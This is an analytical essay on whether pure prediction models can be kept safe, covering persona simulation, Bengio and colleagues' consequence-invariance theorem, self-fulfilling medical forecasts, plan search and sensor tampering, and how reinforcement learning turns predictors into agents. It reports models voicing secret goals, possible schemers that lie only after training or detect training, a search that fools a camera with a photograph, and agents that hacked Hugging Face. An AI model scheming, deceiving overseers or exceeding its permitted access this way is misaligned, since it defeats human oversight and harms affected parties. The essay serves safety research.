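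These models searched through files, edited code and tested their changes, although their developers had never rewarded them for a successful repair. Their behaviour was goal-directed over whole trajectories. The simplest explanation is that logs of this kind usually continue with someone trying to fix the fault, and a good predictor continues them that way. Qin and colleagues report that the models seldom tried to cheat by using outside network access, but they designed the study to measure ability, so it gives little evidence about deception. The study does show that connecting a pure predictor to a computer can produce an agent without any change to the predictor.

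### A goal of the model's own, or a character's

If a base model produced a plan to deceive its operators, there would be at least two possible explanations. The model might have a goal of its own, or it might be predicting a character who has one.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, favours the second reading for most of what language models do. It argues that models learn to simulate many characters during predictive training, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, a base model continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model had David give her a lukewarm reference. The model had to work out what David wanted in order to write this, but nobody would conclude that the model wanted the job.

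Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4, which had been further trained as an assistant. Testers wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, a phrase about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paper clips, planned to keep this quiet and then gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paper clips. Paper clips are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so a model that had to supply a secret goal for an AI character would be likely to choose them.

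They also cite experiments in which developers trained models to write insecure code and the models went on to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. Writing insecure code on request is no evidence of malice, so the difference is consistent with a model that infers what sort of character would write the code. The improvement that Tice and colleagues obtained by adding stories about well-behaved AIs is also consistent with this. But such results do not rule out that the model itself has goals, because it might also acquire goals from its training text.

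Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the characters explain, and describe two opposing views. One compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. The other compares it to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond producing a plausible continuation. The argument for the innocuous box depends on something like the second view being true of base models.

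In a short forum post about their work, Dumas describes a possibility between these two, in which the model has no aims but the character gains some control over it. He mentions an anecdote about stories by base models in which a character produces a magic book and declares that its contents will shape the rest of the story. What the character then writes in the book becomes part of the model's input and affects what the model predicts next, which is input feedback within a single document. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism requires only a model that continues text consistently. A character with a plan could use it to keep the text following that plan, even though the model itself has no such aim.

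Observing more behaviour may not settle which view is right. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because appearing helpful may also serve a system's other aims. Bad behaviour is also weak evidence of a base model's aims, since it may belong to a character the model is simulating.

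*Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes a test that partly avoids this difficulty. Researchers would give a model the first halves of many real documents, let it write the second halves and compare these with the originals. Suppose 2% of the real endings recommend buying more computers, but 6% of the model's do. Real documents also contain characters with goals, so the characters alone would not explain the difference. Ordinary mistakes might explain it, so the researchers would have to check whether the model's errors favoured the same goal across unrelated subjects. They could not test for every possible goal, and a model that recognised the test could pass it by predicting honestly. The essay predicts that current predictors would pass, but considers the test worth running because a failure would be very bad news.

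## A formal case for safety: training that ignores consequences

In the 2022 debate about predictors that turn into schemers, neither side could estimate how likely training was to produce one. In June 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to limit that probability with a theorem, in a paper they revised in July. The theorem concerns Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world from observations and have no goals of its own. Its training data separates facts from records of what people said. Bengio and a partly different group had proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which they considered a danger to the public.

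Bengio and colleagues start with a formula, as the defender of the box did in 2011, but their argument has to cover a trained network that only approximates that formula.

### The predictor and the parts around it

The core of the system, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. The prior gives every causal model of the world some weight, with more for models with shorter descriptions, and the posterior adjusts these weights by how well each model explains a fixed collection of data. This resembles Solomonoff induction, with causal models in place of programs, and it too cannot be calculated exactly.

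Suppose two theories of a disease fit the data equally well and have equal weight. If one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 30%, the posterior probability that it works is 60%. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the project, the system would stop at that estimate and have no drive to run an experiment that could decide between the theories.

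Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor close to its target could predict text as a language model does, because "the next word of this document is 'rain'" is also a statement with a probability. If their argument works, it applies to a machine at least as capable as a pure sequence predictor.

A part called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that may help answer a question. For the question of whether a mountain road will close tonight, it might propose "it will snow". If the Predictor gives snow a 40% chance, and gives closure a 70% chance with snow and 5% without, the probability of closure is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to mathematical proof systems in which a reliable checker uses an untrusted prover's suggestions. The Explainer is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the Predictor evaluates each statement in them. An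 imperfect Predictor could still give a wrong answer if the Explainer didn't propose the statement about snow.

Ordinary software, called the Scaffold, controls which answers the system releases. It includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it releases nothing. The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, while one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.11% increases them by about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block only the first answer.

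The same check can apply to other machines. In *Introducing LawZero*, a post about the non-profit organisation developing the system, Bengio proposes checking whether an action planned by an untrusted AI agent is likely to cause harm, and rejecting the action if so.

### What the training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a candidate predictor for what its deployed predictions bring about. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the training objective, to the rule that updates the parameters and to the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network. None of them may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This forbids:

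- reinforcement learning that rewards answers for their results in the world
- adding the results of the Predictor's own answers to the data during a training run
- choosing between saved versions by their error after deployment
- training the Predictor to improve its expected future performance by planning ahead

Developers could easily break the rule about saved versions by accident. Suppose a bank forecaster has two saved versions, with losses of 0.30 and 0.31 bits on old records. The developers try each in half the country for a month. The second version's pessimistic forecasts make struggling banks certain to fail, so its loss falls to 0.20 bits. If the developers keep it for its accuracy, they have selected a predictor for causing bank failures. Under the rule, they would have to compare the versions on the old records and keep the first.

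The Predictor may still learn about consequences, and must for the guardrail to work. Its training includes hypothetical questions about what would happen if the system announced a particular number. If several answers are self-consistent, as in the bank example, the Scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, and may prefer the one with the least predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the answer that commits to the least about the future. They also admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

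Results of deployed predictions may enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations. This repeated retraining does not reward any forecast for its influence. But the definition covers only a single run. If a company compared several product generations by their accuracy in use and copied the design of the most accurate one, it would recreate the outer loop that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to exploit their influence. Developers would need to apply the rule to those design choices too.

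### The definition as a symmetry

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal as a preference that breaks a symmetry between outcomes. They say a classifier trained with log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its training counted errors about one class twice. By the same standard, a base model is not goal-directed as a predictor, although the text it generates can be.

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, σ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

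Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every pair of questions that the predictor can receive. Here Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictor before an update has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards, in terms of probabilities. The exact posterior satisfies the definition. An imperfect predictor usually does not, because its errors can be lopsided, so the requirement applies to the training.

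They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. In essence, the marker moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the marker. It could steer the marker toward +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

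A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a forecast of 75% at +5 requires one of 25% at −5, and the forecast at 0 must be 50%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is incomplete. A predictor that always pushes the marker towards 0 passes this test because it treats left and right alike, but it still steers towards a target, since swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. More symmetries give more protection. For instance, if the marker moves round a circle from a random starting point, no position is special and the predictor cannot aim for any of them. Real events such as elections and bank failures have no obvious mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection remains for them. They also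 say that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain rule about training signals for later work.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

A network with random parameters is not intelligent or coherent enough to pursue a goal, and the posterior at the end of training has no goal either. Between these points, however, training might produce a predictor that is capable, inaccurate in places and dangerous. The safety argument addresses this possibility in three steps.

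The argument begins with the claim that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. It covers harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, such as a system escaping human oversight. For such a harm to occur, the Predictor would have to repeatedly rate harmful answers as safe when the guardrail checked them, and these errors would have to support the same plan. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

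That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the probability depends heavily on how many independent errors the pattern requires. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless may misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If the whole pattern requires three independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, its probability is one in a million, but if it requires only one, the probability is one in 100.

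The next step is to show that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. Showing that few random networks are dangerous would prove little, since few random networks can do anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort predictors into narrow bands of loss, each containing predictors about equally far from the posterior, and consider what fraction of each band is dangerous. Predictors in the same band can make their errors in very different places, and only a few arrangements of errors would support a harmful plan.

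An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating a predictor's errors as a vector in d dimensions, with the harmful plan depending on m of them. If the vector points in a random direction, those m dimensions contain an average share of m/d of its squared length. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, the average share is 1%, and by the paper's formula, the chance of a share of 10% or more is below 10^(−31). A real predictor answers far more than 1,000 questions, which would make the chance even smaller. But trained networks' errors do not point in random directions, and the paper notes that harmful errors could stop being rare if they lay in directions where the loss hardly changes.

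The last step of the argument is that consequence-invariant training does not reward a predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly push predictors towards the dangerous part of a band. It could do so only by accident, if dangerous predictors shared some feature that training favours.

### The bound

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band of loss at random initialisation. C_bad is the enrichment factor, a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. At every step of training,

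probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In the proof, the dangerous fraction in each band starts at no more than R_shell and grows by at most a factor of C_bad, so it is never more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so the same limit applies however training distributes predictors among the bands.

Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and that training can multiply this fraction by up to 1,000. Then at most one training run in a million yields a dangerous predictor. If training can multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound is 1, which places no limit on the risk.

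| Largest dangerous fraction at the start (R_shell) | Enrichment by training (C_bad) | Limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 10 million | 1% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100% (no information) |

The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. This isn't enough for safety, because a training method that always produced a dangerous predictor could meet this requirement with an enrichment of a billion. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra from the condition on enrichment, and that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. The theorem therefore shows which two quantities have to be small, and the case for safety depends on the reasons for believing that they are.

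### Random networks and trained ones

The rarity of a behaviour among randomly initialised networks is generally weak evidence about trained networks. Almost no random network can translate French, yet training reliably produces networks that can. Bengio and colleagues can reply that training rewards translation, because it lowers the loss, but does not reward coordinated lies about harm. Comparing predictors within a band also removes the effect of general accuracy.

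This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it makes R_shell very hard to measure. A randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a fully trained one, so researchers could not learn what fraction of the networks in the relevant bands is dangerous by generating random networks and testing them. They would need an indirect method, and the paper suggests borrowing techniques that physicists use to sample rare energy states.

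The count of error patterns also treats a dangerous predictor as an accumulation of separate mistakes, but an inner optimiser would produce all its errors from one aim. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a capable network already contains the machinery for planning and needs only a 50-bit description of a harmful aim to become a schemer. The chance of getting those 50 bits at random is about one in 10^15. That is far larger than 10^(−20,000), and an enrichment of 10^15 would offset that improbability. Bengio and colleagues say that their argument applies whether the errors come from an inner optimiser, ordinary inaccuracy or a hidden agent in the explanation of the data. Their definition of a dangerous predictor covers all three, but the estimate of how rare such predictors are may differ greatly between them.

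### Whether accuracy could favour the wrong predictor

Training might favour dangerous predictors indirectly, for example if networks with powerful planning machinery learn faster and are also more likely to scheme. Bengio and colleagues accept that features such as capability and coherence could have this effect. Suppose one in a billion predictors in a certain band is dangerous, but the proportion is one in 100 among those with a certain pattern of gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust parameters. If training always led to that pattern, it would enrich dangerous predictors by a factor of 10 million.

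They expect the real figure to be much smaller, because a large one would require the gradients to contain accidental information about which predictors are dangerous. They propose comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether gradients or other features visible to training can identify the dangerous ones. If so, the enrichment may be large.

Their other reply is that lying about harm makes the Predictor less accurate. They require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that false answers about it raise the loss. They also expect sustained deception to conflict with the Predictor's other answers, since it has to treat paraphrases and contradictions consistently. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

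However, the penalty could be very small, as it could be for a schemer that rarely mistakes training for deployment. Suppose 1% of training questions concern harm, and a predictor lies on one in 10,000 of these by reporting a 10% risk as 1%. Each lie adds about 0.21 bits to the expected log loss on that question, but together the lies raise the average over all questions by only about 0.0000002 bits, even though they could concern the most important decisions.

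The penalty disappears if the Predictor lies only after training. Since it has no memory, it would need a clue that training had ended, either in the question, such as a recent date, or in its own operation. In an experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a chosen sentence. They either switched off part of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise. All the models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could recognize from such disturbances that it is in training, whatever text it is reading. The experiment did not test whether models use this information to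 deceive anyone.

### Whether the posterior recognises the harm

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, which may be wrong about the world. A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the posterior, its guarded answers would raise the probability of harm too much. Suppose the data contain no long-term studies of a pesticide, and the posterior gives it a 0.1% chance of causing lasting damage when a better-informed estimate would be 20%. A predictor that reports 0.1% is honest and counts as safe, but its guardrail would allow answers that promote the pesticide. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior assigns accurate probabilities to harm.

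They expect an honest posterior to reflect gaps in the data, and recommend cautious thresholds where uncertainty is large. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail estimate a range for the probability of harm and judge an answer by the upper end. If the range were 0.5% to 4% and the limit were 1%, the system would withhold the answer or refer it to a person, whereas a single estimate of 0.9% would let it through.

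A malign hypothesis would be harder to deal with. The posterior favours short descriptions, as the Solomonoff prior does, so an agent inside one of its explanations might gain influence over it. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the posterior attributes the data to a malicious agent, it will also give a high probability to the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail will withhold more. People could also find the agent by asking the system how it explains the data.

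This reply is convincing when the agent is in the world that the question is about, such as a criminal who has falsified records. It is weaker for Christiano's simulators, who would choose the hypothesis's predictions about harm and could make it predict none. If such a hypothesis dominated the posterior, a predictor that copied it perfectly would make no errors by the theorem's measure. The paper assumes a neutral prior and neutral data collection but does not prove that these assumptions rule out this case.

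Even a well-informed posterior could allow harm to build up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, below the guardrail's threshold, and the effects add up. After 1,000 answers the log-odds have risen by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior's guarded answers are safe in total. They suggest that a real system could have a fixed limit on the total risk from all its answers.

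People also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs can be imperfect because it only guides the guardrail and the analysis. The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding a forecast is the cautious choice. When a hospital needs a warning about an outbreak, withholding the forecast might do more harm than releasing it.

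### What the case leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. LawZero describes the theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero also excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes. The paper leaves out questions designed to trick the system, data someone has chosen so that an honest posterior causes harm, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The last exclusion would matter if two Predictors read and reacted to each other's forecasts, as rival oracles might.

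To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask only about facts, not about how particular people or other agents would behave. Otherwise a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. A second copy of the system would screen questions for likely harm.

Agents built on the Predictor are a larger gap in the argument, because many users want a system that acts. One objection is that a competitive AI has to run experiments, search for information and use tools. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scaffold or people can do these things. Search results may inform the current answer, but the training must not teach the Predictor to influence the world through its searches. Developers would still be tempted, as Shane worried in 2008, to train the Predictor on the results of its own actions, because this might well make it more useful. The argument would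 no longer apply if they did.

A system that combines the Predictor with an untrusted agent may pursue goals even if the Predictor has none. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

### How experiments could test it

The paper reports no experiments on its two factors, but it describes how to look for evidence against them. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss would count against the claim that they are rare.

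Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If researchers tested 1,000 independently trained predictors and correctly found that none was dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous predictors was below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million training runs. Any realistic test would also have to detect a predictor that lies on only a few critical questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute their claim but cannot certify it, which would need further arguments about how errors are distributed in trained networks.

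## How the use of predictions brings in danger

Even if a developer could show that a predictor had no aims of its own and always gave honest probabilities, people could still cause harm by acting on its predictions. This counts against the last premise of the case for the innocuous box, that such a system is safe in practice because it does not steer the world.

### A prognosis that does harm and still looks accurate

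Doctors use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and hospitals often base treatment decisions on these predictions. If a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. This can leave patients worse off while the model's measured accuracy stays the same or improves, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

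In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer people because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly gives patients who have them a lower chance of survival, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. As a result, the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help and treats only those who gain nothing from it.

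In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. Before the hospital used the model, 50 of the 100 patients survived six months. After it starts using the model, 40 do, because the patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy.

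A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example it rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Average log loss improves too, from 0.97 to 0.91 bits, because deaths in the second group have become more predictable. A hospital that checked only these figures would think the model had improved.

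The harm came from combining the model's forecasts with a rule for acting on them. The model did not shape its forecasts to influence anyone, since it would have produced the same ones if radiotherapy had had the opposite effect. Nobody had retrained it on the results either.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups. Before deployment, either everyone gets the treatment or no one does. Afterwards, only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, and harmful if either group's outcomes get worse. Let s₁(x) be the probability that a patient in group x survives with treatment, and s₀(x) the probability without it. If no outcome is certain and the hospital treats the patients with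 the better outlook:

- the model is self-fulfilling if s₁(x) ≥ s₀(x) in both groups
- the model is harmful to group x exactly when the new rule withdraws treatment although s₁(x) > s₀(x), or introduces it although s₁(x) < s₀(x)

Both conditions hold if a treatment helps everyone and the hospital withdraws it from patients with a poor outlook. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so good results on those records cannot rule out the harm.

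A change in the AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows how it treated patients before. Only one group's treatment changes, and a higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. What this implies depends on which group changed:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
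| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient records, and the theory covers only two groups and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. But doctors do use forecasts to decide whom to treat. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

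A calibration check tests whether 40% of the patients with a 40% survival forecast survive, and here it would show that only 20% now do. However, a model that saved lives would also fail this check. If doctors give a drug to people with a 30% forecast risk of a heart attack and only 15% have one, the forecast was wrong because it led doctors to give a treatment that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if it changes no one's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. If the hospital retrained its cancer model, the forecast for fast-growing tumours would fall to 20%. Because 20% of those patients would survive when doctors acted on the new forecast, the model would look calibrated while the harm continued.

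The harm can also prevent doctors from collecting the evidence that would reveal it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors deny ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts that fewer than 10% will survive, they may not notice when better machines could save more of them. Even if a patient would have died anyway, withholding treatment prevents doctors from learning what it would have done. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this loss of knowledge as separate from the harm to the patient.

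Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also suggest models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. Building these models requires either large randomised trials or records that include all the reasons some patients were treated and others weren't. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

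### Choosing the best of many plans

The hospital made one decision from each forecast. An operator could also have a predictor forecast the results of many plans, then carry out the plan with the best forecast. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes an essay in which Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool shows the user its calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays them, and has no reason to trick the driver.

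If the operator always carries out the top-ranked plan, the operator and the tool together do what the agent does. They form an optimiser even though the predictor only answers questions, and this changes which of the predictor's errors matter.

Suppose an operator uses a predictor to compare 1,000 plans, all with a true value of zero. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the operator acts on the plan with the highest predicted value, it will be the one the predictor overestimates most. The highest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the chosen plan looks, on average, 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans the figure is about 1.5, and with a million it is about 4.9.

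Selection is still worthwhile if some plans are better than others. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan has a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. This is far better than choosing at random, but half of the predicted benefit is error. An ideal predictor would avoid the problem by allowing for its own uncertainty, and so would rate all the worthless plans at zero. But a trained predictor has learned to be accurate on ordinary cases, and a wide search is likely to find plans that are unlike them.

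Rare prediction errors can become much more dangerous when an operator uses the predictions to search for the best plan. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would cause a disaster that the predictor does not predict, and the predictor gives its highest scores to these plans. An operator who picked a plan at random would have a 0.1% chance of disaster. An operator who picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would have about a 63% chance, which is the probability that at least one of them is disastrous.

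The danger also depends on what the search covers. In a scenario from *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a machine chooses what to tell a patient by how likely each message is to end the disease. The highest-scoring message is a terrifying prognosis that drives the patient to suicide, which ends the disease. The reply is that a tool would search for a cure and decide separately how to present it. Separating the two decisions is a safeguard, but an operator who scores whole reports by their predicted results removes it.

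An operator can also select a plan without making a list, by telling the predictor that a plan succeeded and having it write the plan. Hubinger and colleagues discuss using this method to find plans for reducing the danger from AI. This use carries the same risk as other ambitious requests to a predictor. *Tools want to become agents* also points out that a tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources may recommend letting the AI itself act, because an AI is an unusually effective resource.

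### When the sensors show something else

More accurate forecasts would reduce these errors, but they would not help an operator who asked about the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor receives a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search finds the actions whose predicted video gets the best score from that model. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

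Suppose the best real defence gives a 95% chance that the camera will still show the diamond tomorrow, while another sequence of actions, which puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, gives a 99.9% chance. The search picks the photograph because it scores higher. The prediction is accurate, but a thief may have taken the diamond. This can happen even though no part of the system had deception as a goal.

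The owners could install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against sufficiently complex plans, and they think it is dangerous to rely on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. The predictor must represent the photograph in some form, or it could not have predicted the video.

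They consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the truth. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's picture of the situation implies, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers in simple cases, so their training loss is the same. When the search chooses the photograph, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

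Mistakes by the people who write the training answers would favour the human simulator. If 20 of 10,000 answers are wrong because the video fooled someone, the direct translator's true answers to those 20 questions count as errors in training, while the human simulator reproduces the wrong answers and is marked correct. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, and they say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. A guardrail that screens plans for harm faces the same difficulty, because it has to estimate what happens to the diamond, not what the video will show.

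### How a predictor becomes an agent

In the plan example, a person asked the questions and carried out the answer. Developers of language models have automated this process in stages.

The first step is to feed text sampled from the model back to it as input. If this text contains the line "First, find the file with the fault", the most likely continuation is a search for that file. The model may keep no record between runs, but the growing text serves as its memory and can hold a plan.

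Developers then attach tools that run any commands in the text and add the results to it, as Qin and colleagues did when they had base models repair software. The predictor has not changed, but its outputs now have direct effects.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, changes the predictor itself. In predictive training, each update moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log p(x),

where x is text from the dataset, p(x) is the probability the model gives it, and ∇ denotes the change in the parameters that raises the quantity fastest. A basic form of reinforcement learning uses the direction

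r(y) ∇ log p(y),

where y is text that the model wrote and r(y) is the reward it earned. The formulas look alike, but the model now learns from its own output, in proportion to how well that output worked.

Suppose that when people in the training text see a certain error message, 70% restart the computer and 30% read the error log. A good predictor assigns these actions probabilities of 70% and 30%. Now suppose the model is trained with a reward of 1 for each repair, and that reading the log always leads to a repair while restarting never does. The expected reward then equals the probability of reading the log, so training pushes that probability towards 100%. That is badly wrong as a forecast of what people do. The model still outputs probabilities, but they are now a rule for choosing actions, and the reasons for expecting log loss to produce honest probabilities no longer apply.

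AI agents that companies use today have usually gone through all these stages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes such agents from OpenAI, which spent several days in July 2026 hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incident therefore does not test the claim about pure predictors.

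### Why developers make the change

Gwern argues that people will keep turning tools into agents, partly for economic reasons. People use driving directions to get somewhere, and they would rather the car drove itself. People also slow automated systems down. If a human check takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can at most double the system's speed.

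YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, and later changed to reinforcement learning. A researcher on the project said in 2019 that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The predictive method did not account for the later effects of its recommendations, but the new method was trained to do so. The change brought the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

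Keeping a person in the loop may also give a company little protection. Gwern describes chess teams made up of a human and a program. At first the human chose most of the moves, and later picked among the suggestions of several programs. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The human's job has since shrunk largely to preparing opening moves for the program. People who rely on a tool check it less and lose the skill to check it well. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 99% of those, one dangerous answer gets through per million answers. If the reviewers come to read only one answer in ten, about 90 per million get through.

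Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at predicting. Suppose a learner must find, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where the answer changes from no to yes. It needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen examples, but only about ten if it can choose which points to ask about, because it can then halve the remaining range each time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act.

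As Gwern acknowledges, that last argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also concerns performance, not safety. Many of his other examples are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how fast to adjust the parameters. A system can make these choices without being able to act in the outside world. Choosing the next photograph for a person to label has some effect on the world, but it is very far from acting freely in it.

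The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a different objection in *GPT as an intelligence forklift* (2023). He accepts that people will build agents but thinks intelligence and agency can be separated. In his analogy, a next-token predictor can add intelligence to an agent as a forklift adds strength to its driver, without having aims of its own. He estimated that training on prediction had taken 99.9% of the computing used to build the chatbots of the time, and further training the rest. Companies have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so the figure is out of date. If Barak is right that intelligence and agency can be separated, many agents with competing aims could share one predictor. He considers this more likely than a single dominant agent, but not necessarily safer.

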